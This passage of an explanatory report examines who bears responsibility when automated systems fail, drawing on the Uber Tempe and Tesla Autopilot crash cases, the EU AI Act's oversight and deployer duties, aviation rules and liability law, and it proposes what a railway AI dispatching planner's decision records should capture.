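On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, who was at the wheel to take over in an emergency, had been looking down. Elish describes two software failures: the car did not recognise the pedestrian correctly, and automatic braking that might have prevented the crash was off.

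The local police chief said within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault, and a county prosecutor later found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled out of court with the victim's relatives.

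The criminal case looks like a moral crumple zone, but the federal accident investigators divided responsibility more carefully. They named the driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause. They also criticised Uber's weak assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its drivers, and lack of measures against the complacency that comes from watching automation. Uber could have made such a death less likely in the months before the crash, even though the driver could have prevented this one that night.

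A civil jury in Miami divided the fault for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. On 25 April 2019, a driver using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

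In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Awad and colleagues had expected juries to be lenient with manufacturers when the human and the machine both fail. This jury did put most of the fault on the driver, but it still awarded very large damages against Tesla.

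The verdict could still be overturned. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then took the case to a federal appeals court, where it was still pending at the last update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby supporting Tesla, argues that the verdict would create a duty to fit features that are not standard in cars. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Based on the $42.6 million above, that limit would be about $128 million.

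### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely. Overriding an output means refusing or replacing a recommendation, so the Act does not oblige anyone to let operators switch off a safety constraint.

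Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such a system. They must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must check that the data they control suit the system's purpose, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work. These duties help prevent a moral crumple zone, because an employer that gave a dispatcher 40 seconds and no information would struggle to show that it had provided authority and support.

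Whether they apply depends on the industry.

| Field | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Electricity | High-risk if the AI is a safety component in managing or operating the supply |
| Road traffic | High-risk if the AI is a safety component in managing or operating traffic |
| Cars and other motor vehicles | Mainly sector law on vehicle approval |
| Rail | Traffic management is not on the high-risk list; products under rail interoperability law follow sector law |
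| Aviation | Air traffic management is not on the list; aviation safety law applies |

A safety component here means one that directly protects infrastructure, people or property. A grid planner that prevents overloaded lines may qualify, while one that only reduces costs probably does not. Almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to rail and aviation products under sector law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. So a railway that installs a dispatching planner will usually have no direct duty under Article 14 or 26, though it could follow both articles as good practice.

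The Act also leaves some doubt about which planners count as AI. It covers software that infers how to produce its output, including by reasoning from encoded knowledge, but not software that only executes rules written by people. A planner that searches for its own sequence of actions probably counts, but the developer of a purely mathematical optimiser might argue that theirs does not.

A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity and road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

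The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal sets out specifications for trustworthy AI, including how to assure that machine learning works as intended and how people should work with it. EASA planned a further proposal to apply these specifications to particular parts of aviation. In the United States, as Elish notes, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation, however much of the flying the autopilot does.

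Compensation follows separate rules. Nguyen and colleagues note that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so an injured person does not have to prove the maker was negligent. They still have to prove the product was defective. A fairness constraint that worked as the infrastructure manager specified may not be a defect in the planner, in which case the claim would depend on who chose the constraint and why.

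### What to put in the record

If a log contains only the recommendation and the operator's click, the operator will always appear responsible. A useful record also names the people who made the earlier choices. For the nine-minute wait, it might look like this.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint, version and author | Fairness balance, version 7; written by the planning team, approved by the head of traffic on 3 March |
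| Whether it was binding | Yes: without it, Company A's train goes first |
| Data used | Delay balances at 17:35; the planner has no field for medical emergencies |
| Options shown | "Company B first: fairness"; no alternative shown |
| Time available | 40 seconds, 25 of them on another call |
| Operator's choice and reason | Accepted; the screen did not ask for a reason |
| Override right | Recorded reason |

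An investigator can see from this that the dispatcher had 15 seconds of free attention and no sign of an emergency. Company A's telephone log would show the conductor's call at 17:31. Together, these sources suggest adding a direct line for medical emergencies and an exception to the constraint.

The planner should check whether a constraint is binding when it makes the plan, and save the result. A solver that stops after a minute may find a different plan when somebody runs it again, so a later reconstruction could be misleading. The record should therefore include the plans and the data used to make them.

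The time available runs from when the recommendation appeared until the other order was no longer possible. Telephone records can show how much of that time the operator spent on calls. The record should show the options exactly as they were worded on the screen, because the operator might have asked different questions after reading "fairness" than after reading "saves Company B nine minutes, costs Company A nine".

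If operators must give a reason only when they reject the AI's plan, accepting becomes the easier choice, and the record will explain only the rejections. The railway could also ask for a brief reason after a small random sample of acceptances. Operators should give their reasons before they know the outcome, and anything they add later should go in a separate, timestamped entry.

Dispatchers will write honest reasons only if they trust the people who read them. Anonymous ratings like ADA-PMB's can't show who decided what, so a railway needs named records as well. The railway and its staff should agree on who may open these records and for what purpose. Investigating an injury is a good reason to open them, but ranking dispatchers by how often they reject recommendations is not, because it would push them towards accepting everything.

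The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records is too short for assigning responsibility, since an injured passenger may bring a claim years later. Keeping every routine recommendation that long would be excessive. A railway could delete most of them after about a year but preserve any record connected with an injury, a complaint or an override, along with every version of every constraint and the name of whoever approved it.
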